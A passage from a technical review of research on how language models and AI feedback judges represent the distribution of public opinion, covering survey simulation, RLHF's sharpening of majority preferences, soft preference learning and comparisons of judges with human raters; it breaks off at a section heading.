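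Libovický proposes self-correlation distance to detect it. He put 143 WVS questions to four small models in English, German and Czech, asking all of them in each conversation so that a conversation could stand for one respondent. For every pair of questions, he calculated how strongly the answers correlated across conversations, and did the same across real respondents. The distance combines the differences between the two sets of correlations into a single number. It has no natural unit, but it ranged from 0.64 to 0.95 between the human populations he compared.

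The set-up that agreed best with American averages had a much larger self-correlation distance than that. When Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model reasoned before answering and Libovický sampled its answers, its mean squared difference from the American averages was 0.022, within the range of 0.009 to 0.024 between Western countries. But its self-correlation distance was 1.62, because its answers were more strongly correlated with one another than real Americans' answers are. Llama 3 was further from the averages, at 0.059, but had a smaller self-correlation distance of 1.29.

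Every set-up he measured was further from the human correlations than the human populations were from one another. Part of the gap may come from the method. A model that can see its earlier answers may make later answers consistent with them, and correlations estimated from a limited number of conversations are noisy, which also increases the distance. All four models have fewer than ten billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. But with a model of any size, scoring one question at a time cannot reveal a wrong combination of answers.

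Both standards apply to single questions, so a model can meet them without matching how people's answers combine across questions. They are enough for checking a model's answer to one question, but someone who uses a model to simulate a panel of citizens also needs to test the combinations. Otherwise, the panel could have the right totals on each question but lack the political or religious groups that produce them.

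### Differences between countries

Researchers sometimes use "homogenisation" both for a loss of disagreement within a country and for a shrinking of the differences between countries. One can happen without the other. Suppose two countries divide in opposite ways over a yes/no question:

| | First country (yes/no) | Second country (yes/no) | Gap in the share answering yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80/20 | 20/80 | 60 points |
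| Model that treats the countries alike | 50/50 | 50/50 | 0 points |
| Model that gives each country's modal answer | 100/0 | 0/100 | 100 points |

The model that treats the countries alike removes the difference between them but overstates the disagreement within each. The model that gives modal answers exaggerates the difference between the countries and shows no disagreement within either. A study that compares only national averages would find the second model too sensitive to culture but would miss the lack of disagreement.

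In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini how justifiable 13 actions are, including tax evasion, abortion, divorce and the death penalty, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). They used the wording and languages of the WVS and the European Values Study. They averaged ten answers for each question in each language, then calculated each country's score by weighting these averages by how many of its respondents had used each language. They measured the distances between countries based on these scores and compared them with the distances in the surveys.

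WEIRD countries and the rest of the world were closer together in the model's answers than in the surveys. Within each group, distances between countries stayed about the same or grew slightly, except between countries that share a language. Most of the narrowing between the groups came from personal and bioethical questions such as homosexuality, abortion and euthanasia, on which the model's answers clustered around the values typical of WEIRD countries. On cheating and bribery, the model gave condemning answers to nearly every question in every language. On political violence, its answers varied more between countries than people's did.

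The prompts indicated a country only through the language of the question, which probably accounts for some of the compression. For instance, the model's answers in English make up 86 percent of Kenya's result and all of Britain's. A prompt that named Kenya might have produced a larger difference between the two countries. The study is good evidence that switching language doesn't by itself recover national differences, at least in this model, but weaker evidence about what the model could reproduce if told the country. Vicario and colleagues also averaged the ten answers before comparing them, so their results don't show whether the model's answers in any language were as divided as those of the people who speak it.

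## How training moves models towards the majority answer, and what restores the spread

Post-trained models tend to give popular answers more often than people do. Unrepresentative data can cause this, but the usual way of training on human preferences produces it even when the data are perfect. Slocum and colleagues prove this for the simplest case, in which people choose between two responses.

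### How an 80/20 split becomes near-unanimity

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with a reference model, which can usually follow instructions already. People compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns from their choices to score responses. Further training pushes the language model towards high-scoring responses, with a penalty, scaled by a number called β, for moving away from the reference model. The penalty discourages the language model from exploiting errors in the reward model.

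Suppose that a share p of the population prefers response y to response y′. The result takes five steps:

1. The reward model gives the two responses scores that differ by d. It predicts that a share 1 / (1 + e^(−d)) of people prefer y. This formula is the Bradley-Terry model.
2. Training adjusts the scores to minimise the log score's penalty, which is lowest when the predicted share equals the true one. The difference d is then ln(p / (1 − p)).
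3. Let q be the probability that the language model gives y, and q₀ the same probability for the reference model. The second stage of training looks for the q that maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the language model from the reference model.
4. At the maximum, ln(q / (1 − q)) = ln(q₀ / (1 − q₀)) + d/β.
5. Substituting the value of d from step 2 and removing the logarithms gives

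q / (1 − q) = q₀ / (1 − q₀) × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

So the model's odds of giving y are the reference model's odds times the population's odds to the power 1/β. Developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which means a power between 10 and 100. If the reference model gives both responses equally often, the trained model gives the majority's response this often:

| People's preferences | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
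|---|---|---|---|
| 51/49 | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55/45 | 55% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 80/20 | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

After step 2, the reward model still preserves the 55/45 split exactly, as a score difference of 0.20. The minority answer's share shrinks in step 4, where dividing that difference by a small β greatly increases the majority's lead.

This is the same calculation as the sharpening test for evaluators, with a tenth power instead of a fourth. On the inequality question, where the country splits 55/20/15/10, the higher minimum wage ends up with 99.996 percent. This is more extreme than the result for the 55/45 split because the second most popular answer has only 20 percent.

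The derivation assumes that y and y′ are the only possible responses, that the labels come from the population in question, and that both stages of training reach their exact optimum. With more than two responses, people's choices between every pair also have to fit a single set of scores. On the inequality question, for example, the people whose first choice is C or D would have to divide between A and B in the ratio 55 to 20. Real training usually stops short of the optimum, so the formula describes the distribution that training moves a model towards, which a given model may not reach. The formula also applies to direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model, because DPO has the same optimum.

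### Hard and soft labels

Hard labels don't by themselves erase a minority preference. If 55 of a hundred people choose y and 45 choose y′, the reward model learns the same 55/45 split from their individual labels as it would from a soft label of 0.55.

If one feedback judge replaces the hundred people and always picks the majority's choice, the labels imply that p is 1, and the best score difference is infinite. Limited training keeps the actual difference finite, but the reward model can no longer distinguish a 55/45 question from a 95/5 one. Even if the judge picked y′ once in a hundred comparisons, the formula with β at 0.1 would give odds of about 10²⁰ to 1. A judge that can issue only hard labels could avoid this by picking at random, with a 55 percent chance of picking y on a 55/45 question.

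Soft labels prevent that loss, but they don't produce a proportional model. With an accurate soft label of 0.55 for y and β at 0.1, the trained model still gives y 88 percent of the time. For the model to answer 55/45, the judge would have to misreport the split as 50.5/49.5.

Training amplifies the judge's errors in the same way. Near an even split, a one-percentage-point error in the label moves the trained model by about ten points. If the public is evenly divided and the judge's label is 52/48, the model ends up at 69/31. A judge could therefore pass a test against human preferences, with only a very small error, and still produce a model that clearly favors one side.

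### Preference collapse

The other factor in the formula is the reference model. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that its bias carries over to the trained model even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. In the following cases 55 percent of people prefer y, and only the reference model and β vary:

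| How often the reference model gives y | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92% | 99% |
| 50% | 55% | 88% |
| 10% | 12% | 45% |
| 1% | 1% | 7% |

Raising β to 1 stops the sharpening but gives the reference model's bias full weight. With β at 0.1 and a reference model that gives y 10 percent of the time, the trained model gives y 45 percent of the time. This is fairly close to the public's 55 percent, but only because the sharpening partly cancels the reference model's bias.

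In the extreme case, if the reference model never gives y, the trained model never gives it either, whatever people prefer. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse. It can favour a minority response. In the last row, the response that 45 percent of people prefer gets 93 percent or more of the model's answers. Replacing the KL divergence with other measures from the same family doesn't remove the bias, and stopping training early only reduces it.

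Xiao and colleagues looked for lopsidedness in two reference models, Meta's Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. They generated two responses to each prompt and compared the probabilities the reference model gave them. One response was very often far more likely than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect length is partly responsible, because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and so shrinks quickly as the response gets longer.

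This is good evidence that reference models give one particular text a much higher probability than another, but weak evidence that they do the same for opinions. A model can express support for a higher minimum wage in countless ways, and its probability of expressing that view is the sum of all their probabilities. Two opinions could be equally likely even if two sample responses expressing them differ enormously in probability. The problem applies more directly to multiple-choice answers, where a single letter stands for each opinion.

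### Base and post-trained models in 2024

Training on ordinary text has no such built-in preference for the majority. It uses the log score on each next token, so if 20 percent of the people who write about a question give a certain answer, the model does best by giving that answer 20 percent of the time. Sorensen and colleagues therefore suspected that post-training, which lacks this property, makes models less representative. They compared base and post-trained models on the cross-national questions that Durmus and colleagues had collected, and averaged the results over five prompts. The figures are Jensen-Shannon distances from each country's answers, so lower is better:

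| Model | Japan, base → post-trained | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA → Alpaca | 0.40 → 0.45 | 0.38 → 0.41 | 0.40 → 0.47 |
| LLaMA → Tulu | 0.40 → 0.54 | 0.38 → 0.52 | 0.40 → 0.52 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 0.47 → 0.57 | 0.43 → 0.56 | 0.46 → 0.57 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 0.40 → 0.55 | 0.37 → 0.53 | 0.39 → 0.55 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.33 → 0.51 | 0.36 → 0.52 | 0.35 → 0.51 |
| GPT-3 | 0.42 → 0.43 | 0.40 → 0.42 | 0.40 → 0.49 |

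The distance between the models' answers and people's rose in all 18 comparisons, and the entropy of the models' answers fell. The only exception was on a separate personality questionnaire, where GPT-3's answers moved closer to people's. The GPT-3 results are the least reliable, because OpenAI had withdrawn the original models and nobody outside the company could confirm that the two versions were a true before-and-after pair.

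The base models weren't good matches either. Every model in the table was further from both Japanese and American respondents than the two groups were from each other (0.26). Some of the base models' advantage may also come from spreading their answers almost evenly across the options whatever the question, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found. These models are now mainly of historical interest. Hu and colleagues later found that post-training helps where people mostly agree, which is consistent with the formula, since sharpening a 95/5 split changes each share by at most five points.

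### Fine-tuning on survey answers

Sorensen and colleagues suggested that developers might improve the match by training on survey data, but doubted that the improvement would carry over well to new questions. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) examined how this kind of training affects the variety of a model's answers. They used six post-trained models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families, and 31 WVS questions in 14 countries, including Nigeria, China, Bolivia and the United States.

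The training data came from 20 respondents per country. Each prompt described a respondent's country, region, age, sex, education, social class and marital status, and the model learned to give that person's answer. The researchers trained a second version of each model without the American and Australian data. They tested all the models on 80 other respondents per country.

Their alignment score compares the model's answer with that of the person described. On an ordered scale it is

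1 − |model's answer − person's answer| / (number of options − 1)

and on other questions it is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The diversity score applies the same formula to the model's answers for two people from different countries and subtracts the result from 1. Both scores run from 0 to 100 after scaling.

Fine-tuning raised alignment for every model, by between 1.7 and 11.9 points. The other measures changed as follows, with the range across models in each cell:

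| Measure | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity score | 17.5 to 31.2 | 0.5 to 10.6 | 37.9 |
| How often the answer is the most common human one | 38.5% to 41.6% | 45.8% to 57.7% | 49.98% |
| Options used per question | 2.06 to 2.66 | 1.06 to 1.71 | 3.61 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models gained alignment by giving the majority's answer to everyone. The figures are weaker evidence for this than they look, because the models answered at a temperature of 0, which hides any spread in their answers for a group. Suppose two countries both split 55/45 in the same direction on a question. Two people chosen at random, one from each country, disagree 49.5 percent of the time, but a perfectly informed model at temperature 0 gives the same answer for both and gets a diversity score of 0. The human score of 37.9 is therefore not a fair target,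 and neither is the 3.61 options per question.

The alignment score rewards the median answer on ordered questions and the modal answer on the others, so some conflict between alignment and diversity is built into the measures.

The comparison before and after fine-tuning is more informative, because the models answered at temperature 0 both times. After training, their most likely answers varied much less between people from different countries. The models may have lost knowledge of the countries, or they may have dropped false distinctions, since their earlier answers matched the people less well. The diversity score compares only people from different countries, so it doesn't measure disagreement within a country.

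The second row of the table also suggests that the models did not simply adopt the majority answer, since a model that did would give the most common answer 100 percent of the time. After the full training, Qwen2.5 used only 1.06 options per question but gave the most common answer just 55.6 percent of the time, so it must have settled on a less popular answer on nearly half the questions. Three of the twelve fine-tuned versions gave the most common answer less often than people did. These models seem to fail the modal standard as well as the distributional one.

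For example, when asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 53.8 percent of people said "somewhat", but nearly all the fine-tuned models answered "not very much" every time. The models had apparently learned the wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that "not very much" is a safe choice because it is close to most human answers, but "somewhat" was both the mode and the median, and it would have scored higher on their alignment measure.

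The evidence that fine-tuning harms minorities is mixed too. For the Nigerian group that the models matched worst, Qwen2.5's alignment fell from 51.5 to 37.6, but three of the six models improved after the full training. All six got worse when the training data left out the United States and Australia. This is surprising and may mean that results for one small group are unstable.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models by recording the 100 most active neurons in each layer for each question. In most cases, the sets from before and after fine-tuning overlapped by less than 10 percent. They propose that fine-tuning concentrates cultural information in a small part of the network. The result is compatible with that idea, but a model that had only learned to give the same few answers might show a similar change, and the researchers say they haven't shown a causal link.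 They tested only supervised fine-tuning, not RLHF or DPO, so the study can't confirm Slocum and colleagues' formula either.

### Soft Preference Learning

Slocum and colleagues propose a repair that follows directly from their derivation. The KL penalty has two parts. One keeps the model's responses likely under the reference model, and the other rewards entropy, or spread. In standard training β sets the strength of both. Soft Preference Learning keeps β for the first part and gives the second its own strength, α. The optimum becomes

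q / (1 − q) = (q₀ / (1 − q₀))^(β/α) × (p / (1 − p))^(1/α)

If α equals β, this is standard RLHF. If α is 1, it no longer sharpens the population's odds, and a model trained from an evenly split reference model gives exactly 55/45.

An uneven reference model still distorts the result, though much less. With β at 0.1, α at 1 and a reference model that gives y 1 percent of the time, the trained model gives y 44 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent under standard training. The true share is 55 percent, so the trained model still favors the minority answer.

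The ratio α/β acts like a temperature for whole responses. Ordinary temperature flattens the choice of each token separately, which quickly produces nonsense in long texts. Slocum and colleagues asked a DPO-trained model for two-sentence stories about a doctor, and it kept reusing the name "Dr. Amelia". With ordinary temperature set to 1.4, the stories varied more but contained many non-words. Soft Preference Learning gave a similar increase in variety with much less damage, because flattening whole responses leaves their ranking unchanged.

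In a larger test, they trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on a standard set of human preferences and collected 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. They plotted each of three measures of quality against each of three measures of diversity. Soft Preference Learning offered a better trade-off than DPO with ordinary temperature in all nine combinations, and it beat every sampling method they tried in six of them.

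However, quality fell as α rose, and the best results came from settings between standard training and the proportional one. This may be partly because raters in the training data disagreed 37 percent of the time, and much of that disagreement was probably random error, which a proportional model would reproduce. On school mathematics, standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems, and the extra variety helped only on hard problems with many attempts. The same α also applies to both factual and value questions. If 80 percent of raters prefer the correct answer to a factual question, a proportional model gives the wrong one 20 percent of the time.

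These experiments are good evidence that the method increases variety with fewer drawbacks than raising the temperature. They are much weaker evidence that it produces opinions in the right proportions, because the main tests measure how much responses differ from one another without comparing them with a population's views.

### Preference matching

Xiao and colleagues wanted a model that gives each response with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the response's reward. For two responses, this reproduces the population's split exactly. To find the penalty that makes this model the optimum, they solved a differential equation and got −ln(probability of the response), apart from terms that matter little. The average of −ln(probability) is the entropy, so the method maximises reward plus entropy and doesn't use a reference model. It is the limit of Soft Preference Learning with α at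 1 and β at 0.

Without a reference model, the method fails to produce natural language. Meaningless strings vastly outnumber sensible responses, and only the reward model keeps training from spreading probability over the meaningless ones. The working version therefore sets a threshold on the probability that the reference model assigns to a response. Responses above the threshold get the entropy bonus, and the rest get the ordinary penalty. The proportions should then be right among the responses above the threshold.

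Xiao and colleagues tested preference matching on pairs of responses, measuring the KL divergence between the trained model's relative probabilities and the reward model's preferences. The method reduced the average divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

The improvement is clear, but the match is still poor. A model would score a divergence of 1.57 if it always gave a response that the reward model favours with a probability of only 21 percent. A divergence of 2.23 corresponds to 11 percent. The model is also being matched to the reward model rather than to people, so any errors in the reward model remain.

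The method also affected the text. In one setting for Llama-2-7B, with β at 0.1, the average response grew from 131 to 256 tokens under the lowest threshold, and perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts its own text, rose from 5.48 to 6.17. Entropy didn't increase. In these experiments β divides the reward before the matching starts, so at 0.1 the target is already sharpened, and a perfect match would give 88/12 on a 55/45 question. Only the results with β at 1, including the 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, used the unsharpened split as the target.

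### Widening the answers after training

A researcher who only needs a good estimate of opinion can correct the model's output without changing the model. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, May 2026) did this in two stages for the United Kingdom and nine countries at the edges of the two-dimensional values map, including Ghana, Japan and Sweden.

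They first improved the simulated respondents by describing each one with a real person's answers to the ten survey questions behind the map, rather than with age or education. Each answer became a sentence, such as one describing the person's view of religion. Across twelve models, the average error in national means fell from 15.4 percent of the scale, when the prompt named only the country, to 10.8 percent, and for Ghana it fell from 17.4 to 12.1 percent. But the simulated answers still varied much less than the real ones.

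Raising the temperature would widen them, but on an ordered scale it also pulls the mean towards the middle. The second stage corrects for this:

new share of option k ∝ (old share)^(1/T) × e^(b × k)

T widens the distribution, and a computer finds the value of b that restores the original mean. Here is an example with T at 2:

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's shares | 1% | 4% | 15% | 70% | 10% | 3.84 |
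| Temperature alone | 5.4% | 10.9% | 21.0% | 45.5% | 17.2% | 3.58 |
| Temperature with the mean restored | 2.7% | 7.0% | 17.6% | 48.9% | 23.8% | 3.84 |

The right T has to come from human data. Abels and colleagues fitted T on all the questions except one and applied it to the one left out, which brought the variance of the answers much closer to the human variance. This suggests that a developer could use the data from a survey's existing questions to correct estimates for some questions it didn't include. The test questions all came from the WVS, though, and T may not carry over to a different survey or subject.

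Because the method keeps the mean, it also keeps any error in the mean. It can't turn agreement into polarisation either. If the model's shares rise to a single peak and then fall, a higher T makes the peak lower and wider but never splits it in two. In the polarised country, 46 percent answer 1 and 40 percent answer 5. If a model puts most of its probability on 3, even a very high T only brings its shares close to equal, which leaves a total variation distance of about 0.46. The variance could improve a lot while the distribution still had the wrong shape.

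The correction does not help a feedback judge that compares two responses. With only two options, the mean determines both shares, so restoring the mean undoes the temperature change. Ordinary temperature scaling, fitted on human verdicts, could make an overconfident judge's soft labels more accurate, but standard preference training would sharpen them again.

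## How feedback judges compare with the people they stand in for

The most direct way to test a feedback judge is to have people compare the same responses, ideally the people who wrote its principles.

### Collective Constitutional AI

For Collective Constitutional AI (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues trained a model on principles from the public instead of from researchers. About 1,000 Americans took part through Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements by other participants. *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) reports that the resulting model showed less bias on several measures than one trained on the researchers' principles. Huang and colleagues acknowledged that their sample wasn't globally representative.

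Those bias scores measure bias in the trained model, so they can't show whether the judge chose the responses participants would have chosen. A judge could misapply the principles and still reduce the model's bias.

Votes on principles can't show which principle people would put first when two conflict. Suppose 90 percent of participants agree that an AI should be honest, and 90 percent agree that it should be kind. At least 80 percent then agree with both, but they might still split 55/45 between a blunt response and a gentle one. Because they voted on each principle separately, the judge has to choose which one takes priority.

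### OpenAI's comparison with its own specification

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a direct comparison between people and a judge, though the judge applied principles from the company's own Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the best behaviour is a matter of opinion, and ranked four possible responses to each. The judge, a model called the Model Spec Ranker, then ranked the same responses.

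People agreed with the ranker about 80 percent of the time on average when it ran on GPT-5 Thinking. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 percent result reflects the Spec and the ranker together. OpenAI notes that the ranker's earlier training included data on human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. The ranker may therefore have agreed with people partly because it already favoured the kinds of responses people like. Running the same ranker without the Spec would have shown how much the Spec contributed.

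OpenAI also doesn't explain how it calculated agreement between rankings, so it is unclear what the figure measures. If it counted individual people's choices between pairs of responses, on average at least 80 percent of people must have preferred the same response in a pair, since no fixed ranking can agree with more people than the majority. If it compared the ranker with the crowd's combined ranking, people could have been much more divided.

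OpenAI used the disagreements to propose changes to the Spec. In one version, a model suggested new wording, and the researchers kept the suggestions that brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. This method can select wording that improves agreement for one judge but not another, and OpenAI warns that the results may depend on the model used. OpenAI didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant.

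### Criteria written by the crowd

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing a public's own principles. Participants in the same OpenAI exercise had also rated criteria for a good response to each prompt, from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. The cleaned data contain about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts.

They produced two versions. The full version keeps all the usable criteria, including ones that conflict. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion requires leaving out religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another requires including relevant Islamic context. The core version keeps up to four highly rated criteria per prompt that are compatible with one another. A response's core score is the share of these criteria it satisfies. Its full score gives more weight to criteria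 with higher average ratings and, to a lesser extent, to those that more people rated.

The researchers tested the scores by asking 982 people to rank three responses to each of up to 20 prompts, from a set of 140. About 300 of these people had not taken part in the original exercise. One response was the one the crowd had originally ranked highest, and the other two were rewrites of it. In pairwise comparisons, the response a person preferred had the higher score a little over 60 percent of the time. But when the researchers combined everyone's rankings for each prompt, the full score agreed with the crowd's order on 75 percent of pairs and the core score on 76 percent.

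The first figure counts the choices of people who disagreed with the majority, while the second leaves that disagreement out. If people split 60/40 on every pair, a judge that always agreed with the majority would still match only 60 percent of individual choices, so the low individual figure is weak evidence that the scores are bad. The 75 percent is more worrying because the scores put one pair in four in the opposite order from the crowd.

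Even the combined ranking doesn't quite meet the modal standard, because it orders responses by their average position. Suppose three people rank three responses X, Y, Z, and two people rank them Y, Z, X. X's average position is 1.8 and Y's is 1.6, so Y comes first, although three of the five people prefer X to Y.

Keeping the conflicting criteria made little difference, since the scores with and without them ordered about 90 percent of pairs the same way. The full score averages the ratings for each criterion, so the views of people who want something and people who object to it partly cancel out, even though the dataset preserves their disagreement.

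The difference between two scores still carries some information about disagreement. People split almost evenly between responses with similar scores, but more often preferred the higher-scoring response when the difference was large. Hitzig and colleagues fitted a curve to this relationship, which a developer could use to produce soft labels. But the curve gives only an average for pairs with similar score differences. If half of those pairs split 50/50 and half split 80/20, every pair would get a label of 0.65.

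### The alternative annotator test

Researchers often replace human annotators with a model after checking how often the two agree, but there is no accepted level of agreement that justifies this. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test with a yes-or-no result. It needs at least three annotators and, in many cases, only 50 to 100 examples:

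1. Set one annotator aside. For each example, find the share of the remaining annotators who agree with the model, and the share who agree with the person set aside.
2. Calculate how often the model's share is at least as high as the person's. This is the model's advantage probability over that person. Calculate the person's advantage probability over the model in the same way, so that ties count for both.
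3. Test whether the model's probability is significantly higher than the person's minus ε, a discount that reflects the model's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
4. Repeat this for every annotator and correct for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

For numerical ratings, the test uses the square root of the average squared error instead of the share of people who agree.

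Calderon and colleagues also prove what the best possible judge does, meaning one whose advantage probability averages 1. When the test uses accuracy, this judge always gives the majority's answer. A person who gives the same answer ties with the judge, and a person who gives any other answer agrees with fewer of the remaining annotators than the judge does. When the test uses squared error, the best judge gives the mean rating. This mean lies between any one person's rating and the mean of everyone else's, so its squared error against the others' ratings is never larger than that person's.

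For a choice between two responses, the theorem makes the modal standard the ideal. But the pass mark is much looser than the ideal. Suppose a large group of annotators splits 55/45 on every comparison:

| Judge | Judge's advantage probability | Person's advantage probability | Result with enough examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the majority's choice | 100% | 55% | Pass |
| Picks in proportion, 55/45 | 75% | 75% | Pass |
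| Tosses a coin | 72.5% | 77.5% | Pass |
| Always picks the minority's choice | 45% | 100% | Fail |

The proportional judge behaves like one more person from the group, so it does as well as a person and passes because of the discount. A coin toss does only five points worse than a person, a gap smaller than the smallest discount. The test can show that a judge is an acceptable substitute for one annotator, but on divided questions it can't show which standard the judge meets, or even that it has read the responses. Calderon and colleagues recommend other methods for subjective tasks and offer a variant that takes minority opinions into account.

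The study tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed, though sometimes only after seeing examples. No model passed on MT-Bench, in which experts compare two chatbots' conversations, and which is the closest of the ten to a feedback judge's work. GPT-4o matched the experts' majority verdict there 68 percent of the time, and pairs of experts agreed with each other 66 percent of the time. But the MT-Bench test was small, with 120 comparisons and about two experts for each, so the failure is weak evidence that models can't do the job.

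### Training a judge on people's distributions

Most judges give a single verdict. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, instead trained judges to reproduce the distribution of people's verdicts, by minimising

α × KL divergence of the judge from the people + (1 − α) × penalty on the majority's verdict

The penalty is the log score on the most common human verdict. Chen and colleagues included it to make training more stable and tried values of α from 0 to 1.

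The second term can leave a judge with a built-in lean towards the majority, even after "distributional" training. With both terms, the best-scoring judge multiplies each of the people's shares by α, then adds 1 − α to the majority's share. If people split 55/45, that judge gives 64/36 when α is 0.8 and 82/18 when α is 0.4. The target matches the people's actual distribution only when α is 1.

The method also accounts for the small number of people behind each distribution. Before each update, the software shifts the human shares slightly in the direction that most increases the judge's error, then trains the judge on the shifted shares. This should make the judge less likely to fit sampling noise.

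Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B as judges on four datasets. Two contain five people's verdicts on whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The third has ratings of news summaries, and the fourth is MT-Bench. The researchers measured how closely each judge matched the distribution of human verdicts and how often its most likely verdict was the most common human one. They report that their judges did better than GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and models trained only on the majority's verdict. Some of the advantage over GPT-4o may come from the judges' training on 80 percent of each dataset.

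This is promising evidence that a judge can learn to express disagreement. It is weak evidence about national values, because none of the datasets used a national sample and most of the tasks don't involve values. Five people are also too few to estimate a close split, and some of the MT-Bench comparisons have only one reviewer, so that person's verdict becomes a 100/0 distribution.

### The same principle in different models

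Two judges can read the same principle differently. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini. The models had generated the principles as possible reasons for people's choices between responses. A typical principle favours the response that "acknowledges historical complexity and uncertainty".

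The researchers took ten principles from each model and had all six models apply the resulting 60 to pairs of responses from three datasets, one of them PRISM. Each model decided whether the principle applied to the pair and, if so, which response it favoured:

| | Whether the principle applies | Which response it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between different models | 82.8% | 72.2% |
| Agreement between repeated runs of one model | 87.0% | 80.5% |

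The second column covers only cases where both models, or both runs, found that the principle applied. In these cases, different models favoured different responses 27.8 percent of the time. But repeated runs of a single model disagreed 19.5 percent of the time, so instability within models could account for about 70 percent of the disagreement between them. GPT-5.4-nano, a weak model, also lowers the average agreement. The other five models agreed on 75.1 percent of verdicts.

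Rewriting the principles more clearly barely helped. Agreement on which response a principle favours rose to 73.0 percent, but agreement on whether a principle applies fell to 80.9 percent.

A judge usually has to apply many principles at once, which adds another source of disagreement. Clifford and colleagues gave a model a list of 30 principles and asked for an overall verdict, then compared this with a simple majority vote among the same principles. The two methods agreed on only 73.4 percent of pairs. The overall verdicts matched individual human labels 64.5 percent of the time, and the majority vote did so 60.7 percent of the time. With the rewritten principles, the two methods agreed 78.4 percent of the time and matched the human labels about equally often. Clearer wording therefore made the verdict depend less on how the principles were combined, though it did little to make different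 models read a principle the same way.

Disagreement between models is not a reliable estimate of disagreement among the public, because the models aren't a sample of any population. The models agree 72.2 percent of the time, about as often as two people chosen at random from a public that splits 83/17, but this doesn't show that the public splits that way. If the models share the same training habits, they may all favour one response when the public is evenly divided. They may also disagree about a vague phrase that nearly everyone in the country understands the same way. A soft label made from six models' votes therefore shows how uncertain the models are about the principle, and a developer needs human verdicts to learn how the public divides.

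### American and Chinese raters

In *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared judges with American and Chinese annotators, two groups who often disagree. They generated 626 images of food, fashion and architecture, half with American and half with Chinese subjects, and wrote an opinion question about each. Five annotators from each group answered on a five-point scale. Many Americans, for instance, associate convenience-store food with low quality, but people in mainland China see convenience stores as a source of fresh, reliable meals.

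Each group was fairly consistent, but the two groups' average ratings correlated at −0.12. The annotators agreed on which culture an image showed, so they differed in their opinions of the subject rather than in what they recognised.

Six judges that can read images, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6, then rated everything under ten different prompts. The standard was closeness to each group's consensus rating, so the study doesn't test whether a judge reproduces disagreement within a group. These are the average errors in points on the scale:

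| Images | Error against Americans | Error against Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| American subjects | 0.87 | 1.10 |
| Chinese subjects | 1.83 | 0.94 |
| All | 1.37 | 1.03 |

The judges were closer to the Chinese annotators overall, which is surprising given the evidence that models' values are Western. Part of the explanation is that the judges rarely gave low ratings, with only 6 to 16 percent of their ratings being 1 or 2. On the 213 images that the Americans rated 2 or lower, the judges gave ratings that low at most 24 percent of the time. When one group likes an image and the other doesn't, a judge that rarely gives low ratings will be closer to the group that likes it. In this collection, the Chinese annotators were more often the group that liked a disputed image.

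Much of the error was also unavoidable for any judge that gives one rating for both groups. The two groups' consensus ratings were 1.77 points apart on average, so the errors of any single rating against the two groups must add up to at least that much on average. The judges' errors added up to 2.40, so disagreement between the groups accounts for nearly three quarters of the total.

Telling the judges to answer as an American or a Chinese person moved their ratings in the right direction, but on Chinese subjects five of the six stayed closer to the Chinese consensus than to the American one even when told to answer as an American. Showing the judges five rated examples strengthened this lean towards the Chinese consensus. Judges from Chinese companies leaned only slightly further towards the Chinese annotators than the other judges did.

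The study is good evidence that a judge can look accurate when compared with one group and inaccurate when compared with another. It is weaker evidence about the two countries, because five people can't represent a country and all the annotators knew both cultures well, which probably reduced the differences between the two groups. The reluctance to give low ratings may also matter less for a feedback judge that compares two responses, since it can rate both too highly and still rank them correctly.

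### Mistakes that local readers notice

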